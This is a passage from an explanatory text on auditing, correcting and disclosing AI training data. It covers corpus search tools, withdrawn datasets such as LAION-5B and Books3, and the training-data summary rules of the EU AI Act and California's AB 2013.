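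They also found that one dataset from Olmo 3's later training contained exact copies of at least 49.5 percent of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since fixed the error.

### Tools for querying a corpus

An author who wants to know whether a corpus contains her work needs only a membership query, not a full audit. In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that corpus builders publish a small file that supports such queries without revealing the text. Their software cuts the corpus into consecutive tiles of 50 characters, computes several hashes of each tile, and records them in a Bloom filter. The filter is a long row of switches that all start off, and the hashes determine which ones to turn on. To check a new text, the software looks up every 50-character stretch of it and reports a match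 for any stretch whose switches are all on.

The filter never misses a tile that is in the corpus, but it sometimes reports one that isn't, because other tiles have turned on the same switches. For the Pile, Marone and Van Durme set this error rate at one in a thousand. Their filter takes up 27 gigabytes, about 3 percent of the corpus's size.

The tiles make the tool unreliable for short strings. A copied passage of 99 characters or more always contains a whole tile, but one of 74 characters has an even chance of containing one, and one of 50 characters has a 1 in 50 chance. For longer texts, the software looks for chains of matches spaced 50 characters apart, which almost never occur by accident. When Marone and Van Durme tested newspaper articles published after the Pile, they found isolated matches but no chains. Some of the isolated matches were real, including one on an American security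 agency's long name, which also appears in the Pile.

Halima, the gardener in the earlier example, could paste her article on tomato blight into such a tool. From a long chain, she could conclude that the text is almost certainly in the corpus, but not whether it came from her site or the farming portal, because the filter stores no documents or addresses. *StarCoder* (2023), which presents a model that writes program code, therefore provides both a Data Portrait and a full search index. A programmer can check a piece of code quickly with the first and look up its source with the second. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), which uses Data Portraits to study bugs in code, describes another problem. If a snippet is too short to test and the tester adds the lines that precede it, the match may cover only those added lines.

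OLMoTrace starts from a model's answer instead of an author's text. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built it for the Allen Institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. One of these models was trained on 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. The software sorts every position in this data alphabetically by the text that follows it, so it can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. It then works through the answer in several steps:

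1. It finds the longest passages in the answer that occur word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps those with the least common combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their topic fits the conversation.

The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of typical length. If a model's answer includes the claim that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the user can open pages containing those words, see where most of the pages came from, and decide whether to trust them.

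### What a match shows

A match in OLMoTrace shows that the same words are in the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the matching document as the cause of the model's answer, or as a citation or evidence for it. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents or put it together from common words, and the matching document may be wrong.

The absence of a match is harder to interpret. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the matching text, so OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first for snippets of more than about 15 tokens.

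A model can reproduce a text whose exact wording was never in its training data. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token passages that it could complete word for word when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 percent of the passages. Some of these had near-copies in the data, others survived there as shorter fragments, and a few followed predictable patterns such as counting. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1 percent.

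If a chatbot completes a novelist's paragraph, she has good evidence that the paragraph, or something close to it, was in the training data, but not proof of an exact copy. Her writing may still have played a part even if the developer searches for the paragraph and finds no exact match.

Any search also depends on what the index covers. Common Crawl's search tool returned "no captures" for newspaper pages that were still in the archive. Marone and Van Durme suggest that a company could publish a Data Portrait of a secret corpus, but outsiders could not check that it covered all the text the company had used.

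## Correcting and withdrawing a released corpus

When an audit finds harmful content, someone has to be able to remove it. The lifecycle framework's maintenance plan names a maintainer who takes error reports and logs each correction so that users can tell versions apart. Hutchinson and colleagues add that some datasets eventually stop being worth maintaining and that their owners should then delete them, so a good plan also includes an end date.

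Suppose a student finds her phone number in the invented Swahili corpus. Neema, the maintainer, deletes the page, logs the change and publishes version 1.1. That solves the problem if only her own team uses the corpus. But a university in Kampala may have downloaded version 1.0 and translated it into English, and a start-up may have trained a model on the translation. The number stays in the translation and the model unless the university and the start-up act on the correction, and Neema may not know about either of them. The university could delete the page in seconds. The start-up can't remove it from the model's parameters, so it would have to retrain the model without the page or try to block the number in the model's answers.

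### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how much withdrawing a dataset achieves. They studied two collections of pictures of people, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC. The creators of both took them down in April 2019 after critics objected to how the data had been collected and how others were using it. Peng read about a fifth of the papers that cite each dataset or something derived from it, and the three searched for surviving copies.

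| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | On two public download sites | No copy found |
| Derived datasets with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories offering trained models | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

Some of the 2020 papers probably describe work that began before the withdrawal. But the sample leaves out most papers and all unpublished work by companies, so the true numbers are higher.

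Researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M, mostly through derived versions, even though its original files had apparently disappeared. The creators had also given users little reason to stop using the datasets. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised for breaking the university's ethics rules, but not through any official channel. One dataset's website showed filler text, and the other showed an error message.

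The MS-Celeb-1M licence, which prohibited redistributing the data, disappeared along with the dataset's website. Of the 21 repositories with models trained on the dataset, 18 licensed the models for commercial use, although Microsoft had allowed the data to be used only for non-commercial research.

Kenny Peng and colleagues recommend that creators state plainly that they have withdrawn a dataset and why, and make the notice visible wherever copies remain. They also want the documentation to stay available after the data is removed, and conferences to have authors check whether a dataset they used has been withdrawn. These measures take little effort and would probably stop many researchers who don't know that a dataset has been withdrawn, though Peng and colleagues accept that they wouldn't stop people who don't care.

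### LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the clearest test of recalling a web-scale corpus, although it pairs images with text. The German non-profit LAION built it from Common Crawl as an index of 5.85 billion entries, each containing an image's web address and a caption. LAION never distributed the images, so developers who train a model on the index download them from those addresses. Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, was trained on parts of LAION-5B.

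In September 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research centre on online harm, began searching the index for child sexual abuse material. He told Justin Hendrix in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023) that an outsider had noticed suspicious content but could not get anyone to act. People who had come across such material before had mostly shared only anecdotes, because the law bars them from looking for it.

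Thiel's software therefore submitted image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint, a short code computed from the image, with those of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such material. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) lists further methods, including classifiers and searches for similar images. The researchers viewed no abuse images themselves, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

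The search found more than 3,200 suspected images (Fortune, 2023), and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. The confirmed images make up about one in 5.8 million entries, which is far too rare for a random sample to reveal.

Nobody knows the full number. About 30 percent of the addresses Thiel checked no longer worked, and he guesses that the total is two to five times what he found. LAION (2024) later compared the whole index with about 16 million fingerprints from British and Canadian child-protection organisations and with Thiel's own list, and found 2,236 matches. LAION calls this an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands. But the bound covers only material that these organisations and Thiel already knew about, and it depends on exact fingerprints, which change completely if someone edits or even resizes the picture, so Thiel's guess could still be right.

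LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report, and urged everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. LAION (2023) also said that day, after a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, that European data-protection law required immediate deletion.

LAION later complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before publication, whereas security researchers normally warn an organisation first. The complaint is reasonable, because the links stayed available for weeks or months after Stanford found them. But LAION had known its filters might have missed something. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes its lead engineer telling a researcher that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

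#### A correction that nobody could log

A maintainer normally publishes a list of what changed between versions, but here that list would have been a directory of abuse images. Thiel had at first hoped to find and remove the links, but public copies of such datasets are usually kept in systems that record every change, so anyone could have read the deleted addresses in the change log.

LAION hid the matches among many other deletions when it released Re-LAION-5B in two versions on 30 August 2024. The first omits the 2,236 matches and about 65 million other entries that LAION's software had flagged as possibly explicit, so about one in 29,000 of the deleted entries is a match. The second omits about 176 million entries. Someone with an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new index without learning which ones were illegal.

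This is a clever way to correct copies that the maintainer can't reach, but outsiders can't check the correction entry by entry. The totals don't help them much, because the new index has 5.53 billion entries, over 300 million fewer than the original, and neither set of removals is large enough to explain the difference.

#### Copies and models

LAION could only ask people to clean up their copies, and there is no count of how many did. Because LAION-5B consists of web addresses, a developer who downloads the images today will not get those that websites have since taken down, but a laboratory that downloaded the dataset's images in 2022 may still have them. Missing images also make auditing harder. Thiel could not examine the 30 percent of images that were missing, although earlier models may have learned from them.

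Thiel considers the models the larger problem. He told Hendrix that probably thousands of models were based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early version trained on explicit images as well as pictures of children. A company that runs a model on its own servers can block requests and check the output, but nobody can do that for a downloaded model. His report recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless their makers had added safety measures.

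Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight more months. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports more than 6 million downloads in its final month there. Runway, which had published it on the site, removed it the day before LAION's re-release, after one of the article's writers asked why it was still available. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Runway calls the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. Like Microsoft five years earlier, Runway gave users no reason to stop using what it had withdrawn. The model and hundreds of derivatives were still on another site, Civitai, which wanted evidence of misuse before it would act.

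### Books3 and The Stack

Text corpora raise the same difficulties. Books3, the book collection in the Pile, was online for almost three years. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents authors and publishers, got the hosting site to remove it. By then Meta had trained its first Llama models on Books3. Everyone who had downloaded the Pile had the text of the books, not just links that might stop working.

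Correcting an old copy of the Pile is technically trivial, because each document is labeled with its source and one line of code can drop everything marked "Books3". But no author can find everyone who has a copy or make them run that line.

The Stack, a corpus of program code for training language models, had a removal process from the start. BigCode, a collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, collected the code from GitHub. Developers can look up their username in a search tool and ask BigCode to remove their code, which takes effect in the next release. BigCode planned a new release every three months and required everyone who downloads the corpus to use the most recent allowed version (*The Stack*, 2022).

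Few people used the process at first. *SantaCoder* (2023), which presents an early model trained on the corpus, reports nine requests before the first deadline, 31 October 2022. The nine developers had 299 repositories (project folders). BigCode had already left out 161 of these because they had no permissive licence, and it removed the other 138. By the time BigCode prepared the data for its next model, StarCoder, 44 people had opted out, according to The Turing Way, a handbook on research practice. These low numbers are weak evidence of consent, because people have to know about a dataset before they can ask to leave it, though some developers were presumably content to be included.

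BigCode removes repositories by the account that holds them, which also causes problems. In a forum thread titled *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to the NixOS software project objects to the use of their code but cannot opt out on behalf of the organisation whose account holds it. An opt-out request does not cover copies of the same code in strangers' accounts either.

Old releases are hard to keep out of use even after a newer version is published. In *Legal issue(s)*, the developer arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing version 2.0.1, although version 2.1 no longer contained the developer's code, and that BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on 2.0.1. If BigCode trained the model before version 2.1 existed, it did not break its own rule about updating. But that rule applies to the dataset, and later releases do not remove the developer's code from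 StarCoder2.

Even so, The Stack has the most complete correction process of these corpora. The change log in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* records the opt-outs. Users must agree to the terms and share their email address before downloading the corpus, so the maintainers know whom to write to when they remove something. People who pass the corpus on must impose the same terms, but the maintainers don't automatically learn who receives it. BigCode also promised updates only for as long as it maintained the dataset, and gave no end date.

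### Open release against the power to recall

The withdrawn face datasets, LAION-5B, and Books3 all support Hutchinson and colleagues' advice to control sharing tightly wherever people may want to contest the data. In each case, the people harmed could at best get the main copy taken down.

LAION argues the opposite, that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. It adds that scientists can't reproduce research on models whose training data is secret. Thiel, although he was LAION's most damaging critic, agrees about inspection. He could do his study only because the index was public, and he suspects that companies' private datasets have the same problem to varying degrees. A company could quickly delete an abuse image from a private dataset, but no outsider can find the image and report it.

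A dataset's owner could preserve the power to recall the data by keeping it private and publishing only accounts of how it was made. Such accounts would not have been enough to reveal the abuse material in LAION-5B. LAION had published a description of its filters against such material in 2021, but readers could not tell from it that the filters had failed, and someone had to test the data itself to find out.

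Withdrawing a corpus can also obstruct research. Kenny Peng and colleagues cite the critics Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who point out that people need to study the datasets, even bad ones, behind systems in everyday use. Thiel likewise thinks some researchers should keep studying how Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data affected the model.

One compromise is gated access. The lightest form, used for The Stack, requires users to identify themselves and accept conditions. For riskier data, Kenny Peng and colleagues suggest that the creators decide on each request. Gated access gives the owner a list of people to contact about corrections, and a researcher like Thiel could still get in. However, the owner may turn away critics, and nobody knows in advance which outsider will notice the problem. Gating also fails if users leak the data or if the licence lets them share it. LAION gated both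 versions of Re-LAION-5B but released them under Apache 2.0, which allows anyone with access to pass on copies.

Another compromise is to publish addresses instead of content. When a website deletes an image, later users of LAION-5B can't download it, without any action by LAION. But addresses can be harmful in themselves, as the abuse links were, and someone can put a different image at an old address. LAION's stored fingerprints let users detect such swaps but can't restore lost images.

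Whether a text corpus released as a list of addresses can be corrected depends largely on where the addresses lead. Version 2 of The Stack contained only identifiers, and users fetched the files from the Software Heritage archive. *Fresh Data for Coding Models* describes the third version, from 2026, which includes the files again so that developers get whole projects ready for training. Each download is therefore once again a full copy that the maintainers can't correct. A web corpus could also consist of pointers, in this case into Common Crawl. Because Common Crawl does not edit its archive files, researchers could reproduce the corpus exactly, but a site owner's request to Common Crawl would not remove a page from it.

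The best compromise depends on what people are likely to object to. Openly licensed text such as old court decisions can circulate freely with a change log, because few people will want it removed. For general web text, a light gate seems worth the inconvenience if users are required to update their copies and maintainers publish deletions in a form software can apply. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3* keeps a stub, an entry without the content, for every file it excluded from the full corpus. Stubs would suit most text deletions, but not links to abuse material, because the address itself is harmful. Developers should record which version they trained each model on, so that people who find a harmful page know which models it may have affected.

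An access gate has to be in place from the first release to be effective. LAION added one in August 2024, after people around the world already had copies of the old index.

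## Laws that require a public summary of training data

Outsiders can't search a private corpus, but two laws now require developers to publish a description of their training data. Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. California's AB 2013 applies to AI systems that generate text, images or other content.

### The European template

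Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of openly licensed models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. Providers use a form from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and explains its purpose.

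The summary should help authors enforce their copyright and individuals exercise their data-protection rights. The Commission also intends it for researchers and for companies that want to check how diverse a model's data is before building on the model. Providers must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, but can leave out documents that the trained model only retrieves while answering a question.

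The form begins with general information: who the provider is, which models the summary covers, when they went on the market, and when the provider last collected data. The provider then describes the types of content and the languages, and ticks one of three boxes for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Manacá-1B corpus and the Olmo 3 mix, which is about 300 times larger, would both go in the middle box. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, the advocacy group Open Future complains that the AI Office adopted the group's categories of data sources but replaced the precise sizes the group had proposed with these broad ranges.

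The longest part of the form covers data sources, and the amount of detail it requires varies a lot.

| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights-holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
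| Pages the provider crawled | The crawlers' names, purpose and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of website, and the most important domains |
| Data from users | Whether it came from conversations with the model or from other products, and from which ones |
| Model-written text | The models that produced it |
| Anything else | A description |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the provider's public data of one type, such as text. A provider with 10 trillion tokens of public text would have to name only datasets with more than 300 billion tokens. Books3, if added as a separate dataset, would probably fall well below this limit, so the provider could cover it with a general description.

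The last part of the form covers data processing and has two main questions. The first is how the provider identified and respected opt-outs, since EU copyright law lets people copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. The second is how, in general terms, the provider removed illegal content, such as child abuse material. Under the instructions, this does not include "data selection practices", such as those meant to make the model more capable, so the provider can leave punctuation rules, quality classifiers and the proportions of the data mix out of the summary.

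### Naming the websites

A provider that crawled the web must list the top 10 percent of the domains it used, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized firms must list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a crawl covered 34.2 million domains, as Common Crawl's November 2026 release did, a large company would have to list 3.42 million domains and a small one 1,000.

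In 2024, Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency* suggested listing the top domains, because a crawl is hard to document systematically and a list at least lets rights-holders look for their own sites. Sites with little text, such as a gardener's blog, are the most likely to be missing. If the owner of an unlisted domain asks whether a provider used content from it, the Commission recommends that the provider tell them. This would be a membership query for a whole domain, but answering it is voluntary.

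The larger gap is that the duty to list domains covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Common Crawl's releases count as public datasets, so a provider who trains on them needs to give only a name and a link. Halima, the gardener from the earlier example, would have to find the release and look up her page. She could do this if the summary listed a specific release from 2022. If it listed only "Common Crawl", she would have to search more than 100 releases, and even if she found her article, she would not know whether a filter had later removed it.

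The Commission set these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. Providers have to reveal the least about licensed data, on the grounds that rights-holders already know about the contracts they signed. Providers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or "the precise manner in which providers curate the data".

### Deadlines and penalties

The duty took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If they can't recover some of the information despite their best efforts, they may leave gaps but must explain them.

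The provider must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the market, both on its own website and wherever it distributes the model. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes what the summary should say. A firm that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to describe only the data it added.

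Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work is in the training data. A novelist who thinks a company used her book has to pursue that claim herself, with the summary as a starting point.

### The first five documents

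Large companies mostly ignored the duty to publish a summary at first. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the rules took effect and Google released Gemini 3 in November, both with only very brief descriptions of the training data.

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz looked for public summaries from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for their paper *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026). They first checked Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. A wider search found four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss team behind Apertus, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the company Bria AI. They also found a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the template but was not presented as a summary under the AI Act.

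To grade these documents, they broke the template down into 242 measures. For example, one measure is whether the provider gives its name, and another is whether it gives its contact details. Each measure assesses one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a transparency score, and accessibility and comprehension count towards a usefulness score. An evaluator scored each applicable measure 1, 0.5 or 0, multiplied by a weight for importance, and a second person checked the results.

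| Document | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The Apertus team filled in every field and marked the ones that did not apply. SpeakLeash lost points for sending readers to other papers for details of its public data. The Phi-4 document had no section on user data, and its answer to whether Microsoft had used public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Phi-4's low score is a little harsh, though, because Microsoft released the model in December 2024 and did not have to publish a summary until August 2027.

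The overall percentages don't quite match the paper's definition of them as averages of the section scores. SmolLM3's section scores for usefulness average about 70 percent, but the paper reports 86. Apertus comes first and Phi-4 last under either calculation, so the main result holds.

A high grade also does not mean that readers learn much about the data. Blankvoort and colleagues graded how well each provider had filled in the template, which requires very little information about licensed data. Bria AI trained its model only on licensed data and got full marks for transparency in every section on data sources.

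Members of the same team argued in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published on Tech Policy Press, that well-funded laboratories should be able to do what these small projects had done. Their argument answers complaints about paperwork well. But Apertus and SmolLM3 rely on public datasets that their developers were happy to name, whereas a company facing copyright lawsuits may hesitate because of what the form would reveal, however little work it takes to complete.

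### What the leading providers have published since

Three of the six companies, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had published a summary by July 2026, according to *EU AI Act Training Transparency*, a comparison of the completed forms. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had done so by 7 August, when the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). The largest companies published nothing for most of the year in which the duty existed without enforcement. All six then complied at least in part within a few weeks of the date when fines became possible, which suggests that the threat of a fine mattered more than the duty.

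The AI Accountability Lab keeps a public list, *GPAI Training Transparency*. In early December 2026, it listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none. The table gives the grades for one model from each of the six companies and the number of models for which the lab could not find a summary.

| Company | Model | Transparency | Usefulness | Models without a summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
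| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ | 4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ | 6 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C | 14 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ | 0 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3 | C | C | 2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C | 0 |

The last column is a preliminary count. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If it made Sol by modifying Luna, it may not need a second summary, although the laboratory intends to treat such models as separate.

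OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each made their summaries hard to use in a different way. OpenAI put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separately from its model documentation. Google wrote one document for a whole family of models, even though it trained them in significantly different ways, so readers can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic published a separate summary for each model, so readers can compare them, but it used phrases such as "some data was collected up to" a given date, which leave unclear what happened with the rest of the data.

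None of the three named the websites it had crawled. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no provider had done so, although the template explicitly calls for the domains. Most providers also mentioned Common Crawl without saying which release they had used. The missing lists matter to people with a specific claim. For example, Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly copying users' comments to train Claude, and a list of domains in Anthropic's summary could have shown whether reddit.com was among its main sources.

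A Hungarian case shows how much a publisher can need this information. The online news publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), the EU court's adviser calls the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. A domain list that included the publisher's site would have given that assumption some support. The publisher's claim about training might still have failed, since Szpunar also reasons that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled and can disagree with him.

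### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It soon moved on to formal requests for information, sending the first on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

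In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the European Commission had written to developers who had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. She did not name them. These companies had to explain in detail how they comply with European copyright rules. The Commission also asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, such as how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model.

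Companies must answer a formal request from the Commission. If a company doesn't, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for not replying. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, order specific changes or, as a last resort, impose a fine of up to 3 percent of turnover. In November 2026, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and a group of researchers urged EU leaders in an open letter to use all of these powers. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), is mainly about safety, but the signatories also warn that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves.

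In Bovens's terms, the Commission is a forum with the power to question providers and impose consequences on them. Readers of a voluntary datasheet never had that power. Authors and website owners also lack it. They can read the summary and use the AI Office's new complaint tool, but the provider must answer to the Commission.

### California's AB 2013

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its own website before it offers a generative AI system to Californians. The developer owes another before any substantial update, meaning one that materially changes what the system does or how well it does it. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out the twelve topics in the law:

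1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the data serves the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed
4. the kinds of data
5. whether copyright, trademarks or patents protect any of it, or all of it is in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed it
7. whether it includes personal information
8. whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
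9. whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
10. when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
11. when the developer first used it
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, which a model or other software generates

The law applies to systems released since 1 January 2022, including free ones. The only exemptions are for systems used only for security and integrity, systems that operate aircraft, and defence or national-security systems available only to a federal body. Small companies are not exempt, nor, in general, are models whose parameters anyone can download.

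AB 2013 sets no penalty and assigns no agency to enforce it. Legislative staff expected enforcement to come through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute against unlawful business practices. The state's Justice Department has asked for money from that law's fund to monitor the disclosures. A company that posts nothing could therefore face a lawsuit, but no agency is responsible for telling companies beforehand how much detail is enough.

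OpenAI takes advantage of that vagueness in its California disclosure, which describes the data for all of its systems together as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It also states that collection began around 2018. xAI's disclosure likewise names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Will Orr (2026) objects that OpenAI does not tell copyright holders whether their property is in the data. The law does not clearly require this, since developers must state only whether their datasets contain protected material. Almost any web corpus does, so a novelist cannot learn from a truthful "yes" whether her own book is included.

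The EU template is stricter about naming datasets and domains, while AB 2013 is stricter about licensed data because it requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of datasets, with no exception for private contracts.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, has asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. It argues that the law violates the free-speech guarantee in the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds Grok. On this view the court should apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also calls the law too vague. Its last argument is that forcing it to reveal trade secrets amounts to taking its property, which the Fifth Amendment forbids without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources,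 it says, could show rivals which data to collect.

California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, like many other disclosures companies must make, and deserve a less demanding test. It argues that the information helps people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It also says that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

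On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets weaker protection than political speech, and applied intermediate scrutiny. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish the summaries. The appeal is only about temporary relief and will not settle the constitutional questions.

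The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on which facts a company must disclose. A rival who knew the proportions of a company's data mix could skip the experiments needed to find them, but neither law requires disclosing the proportions. A rival would learn almost nothing from the fact that a corpus contains personal information or that collection began in 2018. Sources are harder to judge, because most people already assume that a chatbot's developer used the public internet, but the name of an obscure archive that the company found and licensed could be very valuable to a competitor.

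Orr points out that copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to say as little as possible about their data. If a court accepted every source as a trade secret, it would protect companies from the people whose work they copied as well as from their competitors.

### Decisions that both laws leave unrecorded

The two laws mostly require a summary of what the finished data contains, while the lifecycle framework's five documents record why a team made each decision and who was responsible for it.

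| Lifecycle document | EU summary | AB 2013 | What neither asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | Types of content and languages | How the data serves the system's purpose | Targets, acceptable trade-offs, the people consulted |
| Design document | Large public datasets, main domains, respect for opt-outs | Sources or owners, purchases and licences | Rejected alternatives, reasons for choosing the sources |
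| Implementation diary | Crawler behaviour, removal of illegal content | Whether and why the developer cleaned the data | Thresholds, who chose them, what each filter removed |
| Testing report | Nothing beyond size and general characteristics | Whether there is personal or protected material | Pass marks, error rates, failed tests |
| Maintenance plan | Updates to the summary, links to earlier versions | A new summary for each substantial update | How to get data corrected, who pays for the work |

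Orr similarly argues that people who know what is in a dataset still don't know why it is there or how to contest it, and that a tidy description written afterwards hides that someone could have decided differently. This is a little unfair to AB 2013, which does require developers to say why they cleaned their data. But a company can answer "to improve quality", which would cover a rule that removes spam as well as one that removes African American English.

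The European summary has a field for the contact details of the provider and, for foreign companies, its EU representative. It doesn't name anyone responsible for a particular source or filter. Many of the Act's other duties involve confidential documents, so the AI Office may learn more than the public, but an author could not use those documents to challenge a decision.

Neither law gives outsiders access to the data or a right to ask whether a given document is in it. A person can learn from a public summary that a corpus contains personal information, but not whether it contains hers. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps in disclosure policies, one of which is this mismatch between what the rules aim to do and what they require.

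Suppose the invented Nairobi team offers its Swahili model in Europe and California, and both laws apply. In the EU form, the team would name Common Crawl, tick a box for size, give Swahili as the language and outline how it selected the pages. For California, the team would add that it removed text in other languages so that pupils would see Swahili. Neither law would require it to mention the failed test or Amina's decision about mixed pages, and a datasheet would not either. The editors of the Sheng magazine could therefore read both summaries and conclude that a classifier had failed to recognise their language.

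## What developers disclose and what outsiders can verify

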